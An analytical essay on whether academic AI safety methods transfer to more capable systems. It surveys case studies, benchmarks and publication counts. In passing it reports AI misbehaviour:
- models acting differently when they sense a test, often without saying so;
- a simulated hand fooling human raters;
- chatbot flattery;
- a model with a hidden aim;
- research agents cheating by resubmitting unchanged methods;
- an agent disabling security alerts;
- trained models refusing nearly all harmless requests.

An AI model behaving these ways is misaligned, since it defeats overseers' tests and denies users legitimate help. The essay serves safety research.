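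Much of this ability came from recognizing the format. When the researchers used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance.

Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests on average. The figure fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 percent when it described the situation as real. These results only partly fit the paper's description of benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds on safety in real use, because describing the situation as real reduced compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader did.

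Researchers also can't predict how evaluation-aware the next models will be just by extrapolating from model size. A 2025 study claimed that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law, but *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such simple rise in the model families it covered.

Many of these figures also depend on what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic found less of this voiced awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 than in the model before it. But it added, in a report quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and not always voiced. A falling count can therefore mean either that models are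 less aware of being tested or that they mention it less often. The effects on behaviour may still be small. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged them modest, though worth watching.

Together, these results weaken the older claim that current systems are too simple to show the behaviours of interest. Researchers can now study models that act differently when they think someone is watching. But this also worsens Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, because the abilities that make a model worth studying also make its test results harder to trust. None of these models was caught hiding a plan to gain power. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts on programming tasks, a much milder fault that gives limited evidence about whether a model would hide such a plan.

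### Christiano's case for working on systems like today's

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has long argued that people might build AGI with techniques like today's and no new insight into how intelligence works. If that happens, researchers already know roughly what kind of system they have to make safe. They can't put off the problem in the hope that later discoveries will make AGI easier to control, because people could build it without making any such discoveries.

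Christiano also gives an upper limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know how advanced AI will be designed. Suppose there are several possible designs, and the most likely has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that design now has probability *p* of being right, so knowing the right design in advance would make her at most 1/*p* times as productive, or four times if *p* is a quarter. That is a large factor, but a researcher who waits loses all the years before the design becomes clear. Christiano thinks the real loss from starting early is smaller, since most ideas about alignment depend little on the details of the design.

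The argument holds even if the research fails. Strong evidence that nobody can make such systems safe would give governments and companies a much better reason to agree not to build them.

Christiano's forecast about techniques has held up so far, since most leading models still use the transformer design, but his argument does not defend method A. He is the best-known defender of research on systems like today's, and he agrees with critics that a method can look good now and fail later. He has written that nobody knows how to align AGI built with today's techniques, and he expects trouble if people train powerful systems to maximise things that are easy to measure. Wentworth quotes him at length on this point. In one of Christiano's examples, police who are rewarded for reducing complaints eventually do so by suppressing them and hiding their own failures.

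Christiano's own proposal at the time was iterated amplification, in which people supervise a model with the help of copies of that model, each working on part of the problem. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought that even if it turned out not to be the answer, it would probably share subproblems with whatever mattered later. This suggests that the lessons from such work would carry over more than the methods. It supports academic work that uses an open-weight model to find out why a kind of supervision breaks down much more than work that raises a score by two points without learning why the score rose.

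### Repeated chances to test

A second objection is that A may fail, but researchers will probably notice in time. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can retest every method on each one. In the table's steady case, B catches up with A after about 1.4 steps (15/11), when both still work 80 percent of the time. Researchers would lose some time by starting with A, but they would switch to B long before A's success rate reached 40 percent.

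People who hold this view compare AI to bridges, which engineers improved by studying the ones that fell. They argue that no single new model will suddenly give its owner or itself an overwhelming advantage, because training a leading model costs so much and progress has been so smooth. Some of them also accept that developers may have to get safety right the first time they build a system that could take control. They say this doesn't mean, as pessimists tend to assume, that developers can learn nothing from the failures of weaker systems beforehand.

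There is some evidence for this kind of learning. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods, after incidents with the model. It turned the failures into new tests and found that models which improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is the company's account of its own product, but it describes tests whose results carried over to real use, which researchers have not shown for most academic benchmarks. Because the tests are built from observed failures, the method works only for kinds of failure that people can notice.

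Gradual progress also helps only if somebody tests the losing method again. In the example, other groups adopted A after it won, and nobody had an obvious reason to keep B working on new models. By step 2, B might exist only as an old paper and some code that no longer runs. An academic could repeat the comparison with modest equipment and little time or money. But reviewers who want something new may not be impressed by a rerun of a method that lost two years ago, so the same incentives that favored A could also delay the discovery that A is no longer the better method.

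### When trial and error fails

Wentworth accepts that trial and error usually works. He argues that if it works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, because they will notice problems and fix them. He concludes that anyone who wants to improve humanity's chances should concentrate on the cases where it fails. He mentions a sudden jump in capability and deliberate deception as causes of failure, but he considers others more robust, especially training that hides problems and people not knowing what to look for.

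One objection to Wentworth is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities, so it could survive mistakes that people discovered only after a disaster.

A stronger reply is that someone has to do the trial and error. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that trial and error would be enough. If more research on visible problems raised the chance of survival by 2 points in that case, it would raise the overall chance by 1.4 points. If research on hidden problems raised the chance of survival by 1 point in the other case, the overall gain would be only 0.3 points. Wentworth's advice follows if companies would fix the visible problems without help, so that extra research on them adds almost nothing. That is plausible for faults that annoy customers, but less so for rare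 or expensive ones. The comparison also depends on whether anyone knows how to make progress on hidden problems, which he doesn't address in this argument.

The two sides could agree that method A will eventually fail. They disagree about whether tests will reveal its failures while they are still small enough to correct. Believers in gradual progress assume the steady fall in the table, while critics expect the sudden or the hidden one. A slow decline that nobody can see is just as dangerous as a fast one, so showing that capability will grow smoothly for decades would answer the worry about a sudden jump, but not Wentworth's example of the software executive.

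Recent evidence is mixed on how suddenly a model's behavior can change and how easily outsiders can notice. If peralice's result holds up, a model's response to being told about a test changed sharply from one version to the next, although nothing suggests an equally sharp jump in general capability. But an outsider found this soon after the model's release by adding one sentence to a prompt. Awareness that a model doesn't voice is harder to detect, and researchers who can only read the model's answers may miss it.

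Academics with open-weight models can study the models' internal activity as well as their answers. Nayan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small models to tell test prompts from real ones. The probes still scored above 0.98 after the prompts were reworded so much that the models' own answers were worse than chance. Like models, probes can respond to a test's format rather than its purpose, so that score may partly reflect format rather than awareness. If researchers can rule that out, probes could reveal some of the changes that a benchmark based on answers would miss.

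## What happened to earlier safety methods as systems changed

AI has changed enormously since the mid-2010s, so what became of the safety methods of that period is some evidence about the transfer premise.

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside, who had argued for studying microcosms, were pessimistic about how long methods last. They described machine learning as a field of creative destruction, where a new technique can make nearly everything before it obsolete. By their account, almost nothing survived from language processing before BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Image recognition changed about as completely after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that people would still use, but could have built a dataset or recruited students who later became professors.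 Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that datasets, research communities and a culture of safety survive changes of technique.

Their examples come from work on making AI more capable, where developers drop a technique as soon as another scores higher. For safety, they offered a forecast instead. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, seemed ready to be replaced in this way, and the safety methods built on it might be dropped too. The cases below allow a rough check of both the general claim and the forecast.

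### Four outcomes

A method that people no longer use may have disappeared for several reasons, and only some of them support the worry about academic research:

| Outcome | What happened | Bearing on the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Never worked as claimed | Better tests showed that the method failed even on the systems of its day | Supports the measurement premise more than the transfer premise |
| Matched by scale alone | Ordinary training of larger models on more data gave the same benefit | The method was unnecessary, though it may still work |
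| Lost its subject | The new kind of system had nothing for the method to act on | Supports the transfer premise |
| Carried over | The method still works on later systems | Counts against the transfer premise |

The outcome depends partly on how narrowly one describes a method. An idea can carry over while every detail of the original procedure changes.

### Tiny changes to images

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier give it a different label. Many groups then proposed defences. A typical benchmark let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The score was the share of test images that the classifier still labelled correctly after the worst change the testers could find. A useless defence could therefore get a high score if the testers missed the changes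 that fooled the classifier.

Published defences often failed when other researchers tested them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading conferences and got past all of them. They had picked these papers to illustrate mistakes in testing, so the failure rate across the field was probably lower. Adversarial training, the best-known defence that has held up, shows the classifier altered images while it learns and gives real but partial protection. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe small image changes as a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work.

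Even a perfect defence against restricted changes to a model's input might have been of little use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cited some 70 papers that treated resistance to such changes as a gain in security. They argued that most papers on these defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. For example, a person who illegally streams a boxing match wants to get past a copyright filter but does not need to hide the changes to the video, because viewers will tolerate a visibly altered picture. They asked researchers to name at least one realistic situation that fits the rules they study.

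Limiting attackers to small changes was still scientifically useful. Real attackers can make small changes too, so a classifier that fails against them is not secure, and researchers could compare defences under the same limit. Attacks on language models have no such natural limit on the input. A slightly altered picture of a cat should still be classified as "cat", but instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues conclude that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses.

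Rando and colleagues also respond to two objections. The first is that newer models are harder to attack, which suggests progress. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but say that protection against the worst ones has barely improved. The second is that research looks harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real security. They reply that a field unable to solve a small, precisely defined problem has little hope of solving a large, vague one, and they recommend returning to well-defined problems for scientific purposes. Gilmer and colleagues objected to such problems when researchers presented them as security, so the two papers are compatible if researchers state whether their purpose is science or security.

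Most of these defences never worked as claimed, even on the classifiers their inventors tested, so they are poor examples of methods that work until systems become more capable. Some practices survived the move to language models. Developers still train models on known attacks, although without a limit that would let them calculate how much protection this gives. Researchers still test a defence against someone who knows how it works. Some of the same people also still work on the problem, including Carlini and Tramèr, who helped write the 2025 paper.

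### Pictures of an unfamiliar kind

A classifier that learned from photographs may fail on cartoons. Research on domain generalization tries to train a system on several kinds of data, or domains, so that it also works on a kind that was not in its training data. This resembles a central problem in safety, since developers want good behaviour in training to continue in situations they did not foresee.

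By 2020 researchers had published dozens of special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the best published results with ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error. They gave ordinary training a larger network than most earlier papers had used, more varied versions of each image, and careful tuning. These are the percentages of correct labels on unseen domains:

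| Test | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches (PACS) | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Photographs from four collections (VLCS) | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Household and office objects in four styles (Office-Home) | 65.5 | 67.5 |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to improve accuracy on kinds of data not seen in training. The comparison covered seven datasets under equal conditions and required training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, and the eight methods averaged between 65.5 and 67.2 percent. Under two other ways of choosing each method's settings, none of them beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

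Those settings explain one apparent success. In one dataset, the colour of a digit helps to predict its label in the training domains but can mislead in the hidden one. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for patterns that hold in every domain, scored 51.8 percent on this dataset, and ordinary training scored 52.0. When the researchers could use labelled examples from the hidden domain to pick the settings, invariant risk minimization rose to 70.2 percent and ordinary training only to 58.5. So the method worked as intended only with help from data it was supposed to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were two of the method's inventors, so they were unlikely to be biased against it.

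"Matched by scale alone" fits this case only roughly, because the improvement over earlier papers came from tuning and image variation as well as a bigger network. Every method in the equal comparison had the bigger network, so the experiment can't show whether the special methods had helped on smaller ones. Scale may have overtaken them, or they may never have worked as claimed. Running all nine methods on a small and a large network would show which is true. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute the earlier work, because some special methods might still gain from better tuning.

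*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared artificial changes to images, such as added noise, with changes that arise naturally when someone collects new photographs. Most methods that helped with artificial changes did little for natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images.

Researchers now usually start from a large model already trained on a huge collection of images and captions. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split the test images by how well such a model already matched them with words. The special methods did well on the well-matched images and poorly on the others. One leading method came close to the best achievable score on the first group but scored far lower on the second. The methods seem to have relied on what the large model already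 knew. The paper still concludes that better methods are worth looking for, because no large model's training will cover all the specialised data it is used on. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) still described ordinary training as a strong baseline.

The lesson for academic safety research is that a hundred papers can each report a gain over the last one while none improves on a well-tuned version of the obvious approach, if nobody makes that comparison. A fair test revealed this problem after five years of larger models had not.

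### Penalties for side effects

A robot told to fetch a cup may knock over a vase if its instructions don't mention vases. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to write a general penalty for such side effects. They tested it in gridworlds, including a set that DeepMind published in 2017. In one of these, taking the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck.

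Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a penalty for any action that changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. In simplified form, the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* after that action. The number of other goals is *n*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only other goal is to have the box in the middle of the room. *Q* for that goal is 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it pushes the box into the corner. With λ at 1, the penalty for pushing the box is 0.9. If the short route adds only 0.1 to the ordinary reward, the agent goes around the box instead.

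A room with one box is arguably too simple a test. In 2019 the nonprofit Partnership on AI released SafeLife, a larger test in which patterns of cells grow and move by themselves, so the agent has to tell its own effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Turner and two colleagues at Oregon State University reported in 2020 that, with a penalty calculated from a single randomly generated goal, agents completed their SafeLife tasks with far fewer side effects and somewhat less reward. The method had transferred from tiny worlds to a richer one of the same general kind.

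Then the leading systems became language models. The penalty needs a short list of possible actions, a clear definition of doing nothing, and an estimate of how well the agent could pursue other goals. None of these is readily available for a chatbot choosing its next word, so the method no longer suited the leading systems. In this case, Hendrycks and Woodside's forecast about reinforcement learning looks right.

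The problem itself has come back. The agent that turned off security alerts, in the incident that OpenAI described, caused a side effect in the sense these researchers meant. Coding agents also have clearer actions and a clearer do-nothing option than chatbots do, although doing nothing for a week while a server fails isn't harmless. It was therefore too early in 2022 to dismiss the gridworld research because it didn't seem to apply to chatbots. The field has so far kept only the description of the problem and some of the researchers. Turner, for example, is an author of 2025 work that uses a different method to train language models to resist flattery and jailbreaks.

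### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and any one number may help represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept, so that people could check whether a model was representing a concept such as deception. From 2023 the technique became one of the most popular in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of models.

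Autoencoders at first competed on how accurately they could rebuild the original numbers from how few entries. This is easy to measure, but it is a proxy, since an accurate dictionary may still be no help in making a model safe. In 2025 several groups tested whether the technique helped with practical tasks:

- A team at Stanford compared ways of detecting a concept inside a model and of steering the model towards it. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task, and simply asking the model in the prompt steered it best.
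- A team led from MIT used 113 datasets to test whether autoencoders improve probes of a model's internal activity. They sometimes won on one dataset, but adding them to a set of standard techniques gave no consistent gain.
- Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did better, especially on unfamiliar data, and the team gave the technique lower priority.

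So autoencoders did not work for detection and steering as their supporters had hoped. In all three tests, though, the researchers knew what concept they were looking for. A dictionary should be more useful to someone who doesn't know. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden aim, and the three teams with full access found it, partly with autoencoders. But those teams also had the training data, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoders contributed.

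This case supports the view that the field corrects itself. The technique lost much of its standing about two years after it became popular, and one of the groups that had invested most in it published the negative results. Comparing the technique with a simpler method was enough to expose the problem, without a jump in AI capability.

### From a simulated robot to chatbots

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a program a task that nobody can easily score. A person watches two short clips of, for instance, a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

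*e*^(*r*₁) / (*e*^(*r*₁) + *e*^(*r*₂)),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. The robot then practises to get high scores from the reward model. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

The method often did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and sometimes did worse, on the standard benchmarks of the day, which were simulated robots and Atari games. The comparison favored ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true score while the new method did not. The new method's advantage was that it could learn tasks that had no score, such as the backflip. Someone who ranked methods only by benchmark results would have passed over the one that mattered most for the next decade, as reviewers did with method B in the earlier example.

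OpenAI used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights but was not trained this way. The number of comparisons also grew. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports over 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, roughly 1,500 times as many as the backflip took.

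Nearly every component of the method has changed since 2017. Text has replaced video clips, and models now do some of the judging. Many developers use direct preference optimization, a 2023 technique from Stanford that trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. But the core idea of learning from comparisons carried over, and it did so within reinforcement learning, where Hendrycks and Woodside expected safety methods to be most at risk.

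Preference learning's main weakness also carried over from toy systems to chatbots. The 2017 researchers described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to satisfy the viewer instead, by moving between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. This was an early sign of how the method might eventually fail. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear have the same fault, and in Ren's data that fault grew with capability. The success of preference learning is a strong counterexample to the claim that nothing from toy systems lasts. It is much weaker evidence that the method will work for advanced AI, because the method succeeded while people could still judge most of what chatbots wrote.

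### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August 2026 a team from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley asked whether AI agents could do this kind of research. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's model Claude had looked for ways to train strong models under weaker supervisors. In the new study, each group of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one failure in a small open-weight model. The ten failures studied included deception, flattery, jailbreaks, power seeking and social bias. Each agent read earlier papers, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

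On each benchmark, the study measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five target benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each one. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives a mean of zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one of them. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

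This shows only that the agents could win on benchmarks. The study also ran three tests of whether the gains went further:

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld benchmark | Questions or scenarios from a source the agents never saw | Better than the untrained model for all ten failures |
| Audit | Another model invented situations and talked to the trained model for up to five turns | Safer for almost every failure and length of conversation |
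| Larger models | The same method, applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | The gains on the withheld benchmark persisted |

The audit is the best of these tests because the researchers had already used the withheld benchmark to choose which method to audit and to try on larger models. The withheld benchmarks were also close to the target benchmarks by design. Each had to test the same mechanism as its target, so a method for reducing lying under pressure was never tested on a model that lies because someone tells it to. For power seeking, the withheld test was a different set of games taken from one of the target benchmarks.

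A further experiment resembles the situation of an academic who competes on a single benchmark. The researchers gave one group of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9 percent on a third, where the model became less safe. The researchers repeated this for jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, each aiming at a different benchmark. Every group made progress on its own benchmark, but on average almost none of that progress carried over to the benchmarks the group had not seen. Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, it answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

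High ranks also improved safety less than they seemed to. For each of two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different points in the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the figures were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods achieved nearly all the improvement, and the winners added little or none. With so few methods audited, this is only a hint, and the small models may have been near the limit of how safe they could become. But if the pattern is general, the last few points on a leaderboard, which decide who has the record, add the least safety outside the benchmark.

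The methods lowered scores for following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops because its samples were too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in the Anthropic blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that the chosen methods preserve general capability. In the other version they write "largely preserves", which fits the figures better.

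These methods carried over, at least across a modest gap in model size. Training a model 4.7 times as large on the same amount of data takes about 4.7 times the computing power. At the recent rate of growth, with computing power doubling every five months, leading developers make that increase in about 11 months. If the data grows in proportion to the model, the increase takes about 22 months. All the models in the main experiment were far behind the best of their time, and nothing in it resembled a system whose work people can't judge.

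The agents also relied heavily on published techniques. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on a 2023 idea, training a model on examples where it gives the true answer whatever the user believes. For power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on preferences between answers. The 2023 techniques therefore still worked on several later models, though agents that start by reading the literature will naturally favor published methods.

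The researchers also used old datasets, as Hendrycks and Woodside would expect. They measured general ability partly with MMLU, a set of exam questions that Hendrycks and others published in 2021, and one of the withheld tests used science questions from 2017. These datasets were still useful partly because the models were small. The researchers accepted a safety benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 on it. Fewer old benchmarks would qualify with stronger models, so datasets also become obsolete, though more slowly than methods.

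Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed methods, and the best automated method beat theirs on all seven failures they worked on. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't see a score and try again, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. If agents can win on established benchmarks at that price, academics have less reason to compete there, whether or not the winning methods keep working as systems change.

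### Universities and companies

The worry concerns universities in particular, so it matters where these methods came from and who found out how they held up:

| Case | Developed by | Tested later by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against image changes | Universities and companies | Universities and Google | Most never worked as claimed |
| Domain generalization | Universities; Facebook | Facebook | Probably matched by scale |
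| Side-effect penalties | Universities; DeepMind | Few people | Lost their subject |
| Sparse autoencoders | Companies; some academics | Stanford, MIT, Google DeepMind | Did not work as hoped for detection and steering |
| Preference learning | OpenAI and DeepMind; later Stanford | OpenAI and other developers | Carried over |
| Automated researchers' methods | Anthropic and Berkeley | The same team | Carried over to somewhat larger models |

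Companies contributed to both successes. They may have judged better which problems would matter, but they also decide which methods go into their products. OpenAI helped to invent preference learning and then built the chatbots that use it. An equally good method from a university might have needed a company to take an interest before anyone knew whether it worked on later systems. Companies also contributed to the disappointments, including sparse autoencoders, which were largely their project. Universities produced some of the most useful corrections, as well as the most widely used later form of preference learning.

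In none of the six cases did a method clearly do what critics fear most, which is to work as claimed on one generation of systems and then fail on a more capable generation of the same kind. Two kinds of method failed under better tests, one was probably unnecessary, and one stopped being applicable. Preference learning may still become a clear example, because there is already a known reason to expect it to fail.

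### A fair sample

We cannot estimate a success rate from these six cases. People remember them because someone famous refuted the method or because it became standard in chatbots. Methods that failed or kept working in a niche without attracting attention are missing from this list. Several cases were never mainly about advanced AI, and another reader might classify the outcomes of domain generalization or autoencoders differently. Even if the six were a random sample, two successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent.

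To get a fair sample, researchers would randomly draw 100 papers from a complete list, such as every safety paper at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2021 that claimed the best result on a benchmark. They would define each possible outcome before running any experiments. They would then apply each method to a current open-weight model and compare it with ordinary training that had been tuned equally. Two people who did not know the original results would classify the new ones. If 30 of the 100 methods still worked, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way.

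That figure would need to be compared with the same figure for 100 methods that lost on the same benchmarks, because most methods in any field fade and the worry is that benchmarks pick the wrong ones. If 30 percent of the winners and 15 percent of the losers carried over, benchmarks would have been a useful guide, and samples of this size would probably be large enough to show it. If the losers carried over as often as the winners, a decade of record scores would have been no help in deciding which methods to keep. Losing methods are harder to find because many were never published, but papers usually report the rivals they beat.

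Rebuilding old safety methods from their papers used to be too laborious for anyone to attempt, but automated researchers might now be able to do it. At $4 an hour, and assuming ten hours for each of the 200 methods, the agents would cost about $8,000, excluding GPUs. Someone would still have to check the work, because agents in the August study were caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

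## What academic safety researchers work on, compared with companies and nonprofits

Six well-known methods are too few to show how most academic safety researchers spend their time. The allocation premise claims that much of their work consists of methods that win on benchmarks but will fail for advanced AI, and that this work displaces something better. Counts of published papers help somewhat in assessing the first claim, but they depend heavily on how the person counting defines a safety paper.

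### What counts as a safety paper

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed research published by 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases for a term for AI combined with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and 117 more by following citations from eleven influential works. After screening, they kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that rewrite their own code.

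Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is much broader than work on threats to humanity's survival. Their method favored that conclusion, because a search for "robust" is bound to find a lot of research on noisy data.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Their definition covers any work that reduces harm from AI or makes models more reliable, including studies of bias in products already on sale. After dividing credit for shared papers, they found that this research made up 12 percent of the universities' output and 16 percent of the companies'.

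*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a narrower definition, covering research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and 2,182 (3.1 percent) met this definition. Silva took the definition from companies' safety policies to criticise it, arguing that it leaves out harm to Black people, however severe. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers mention race.

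*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, applied a similar method to three large machine-learning conferences. It found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794, and their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

The next table shows how three of these definitions would treat four invented works, assuming that the dates and authors qualify:

| Work | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Strauss and colleagues | Silva |
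|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier that copes with wrong labels | Safety | Not generative AI | Reliability |
| An audit of racial bias in a medical chatbot | Too specific | Safety | Ethics |
| Training that helps a chatbot resist jailbreaks | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A forum post on the theory of rational agents | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A broad definition of AI safety makes the academic contribution look large because it includes people who never claimed to be preparing for advanced AI. Silva's definition comes closer to the work that the worry is about. Some researchers define the field by organisation instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its collection of safety papers partly from 35 chosen laboratories, which tends to make those laboratories look central.

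Whether universities or companies lead also depends on the measure. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the companies published fewer papers on generative AI, but their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Two counts by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications, give opposite results. *Still a drop in the bucket* names Google among the three biggest producers of safety articles and ranks Carnegie Mellon first for highly cited ones. *The state of global AI safety research* names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers and ranks Google first for highly cited articles.

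### Topics and tests

Silva and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also sorted their safety papers by topic:

| Topic | Silva (ten conferences, 2020–2025) | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (three conferences, 2019–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 35% | 28% |
| Alignment training | 18% | 20% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial robustness | 6% | 13% |
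| Scalable oversight | 5% | 7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how rational agents reason) | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Neither count separates universities from companies. But according to the forum post, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together these make up at most about a tenth of the total, and most of the rest probably came from universities.

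The row on control and scheming shows how little academic work addresses systems that deceive their developers or escape their control. Silva likewise says that the dangers people cite when they argue for safety research hardly appear in peer-reviewed papers. Method B from the earlier example, in which a second model helps raters find mistakes, is a form of scalable oversight, the subject of about one paper in fifteen or twenty.

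Silva's figures on evidence fit the worry even better. Of the safety papers, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics and 1.1 percent, or about 24 papers, included studies of people, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers. Testing method B takes human raters, and few researchers publish that kind of experiment. These figures come from titles and abstracts, so they miss some human studies. Automated metrics can also show whether a gain holds on a larger model, so 93.8 percent is not the share of papers that aim for benchmark records.

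A method's topic is also a poor guide to whether it will last. Interpretability includes sparse autoencoders, which disappointed their supporters, and probes, which might reveal things that don't show in a model's answers. Interpretability was the biggest academic topic, but it was also popular outside universities. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that 17 safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance.

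Academics and companies differ on how to secure AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions as the agent works. Academic research leans towards defences that need no human. Eight papers studied one such defence, labelling which information an agent can trust, but none of the products used it. The 2026 paper treats this as a sign that academics should pay more attention to people. The opposite may be true for advanced AI, because asking a person to approve each action works only while the person understands the action. A defence that none of these products uses today could therefore be more useful later. Companies also have good reason to choose what works on present systems.

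### Leech's estimate

Academics may also contribute to safety through papers that none of these counts would include, as Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He compared academia with the safety community connected with effective altruism, which was small even compared with a single academic subfield and had some members at universities. Leech also thought that capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety work, which overlaps with long-term safety work. If so, a small fraction of academia's enormous output might contribute more to safety than a small community that works on nothing else.

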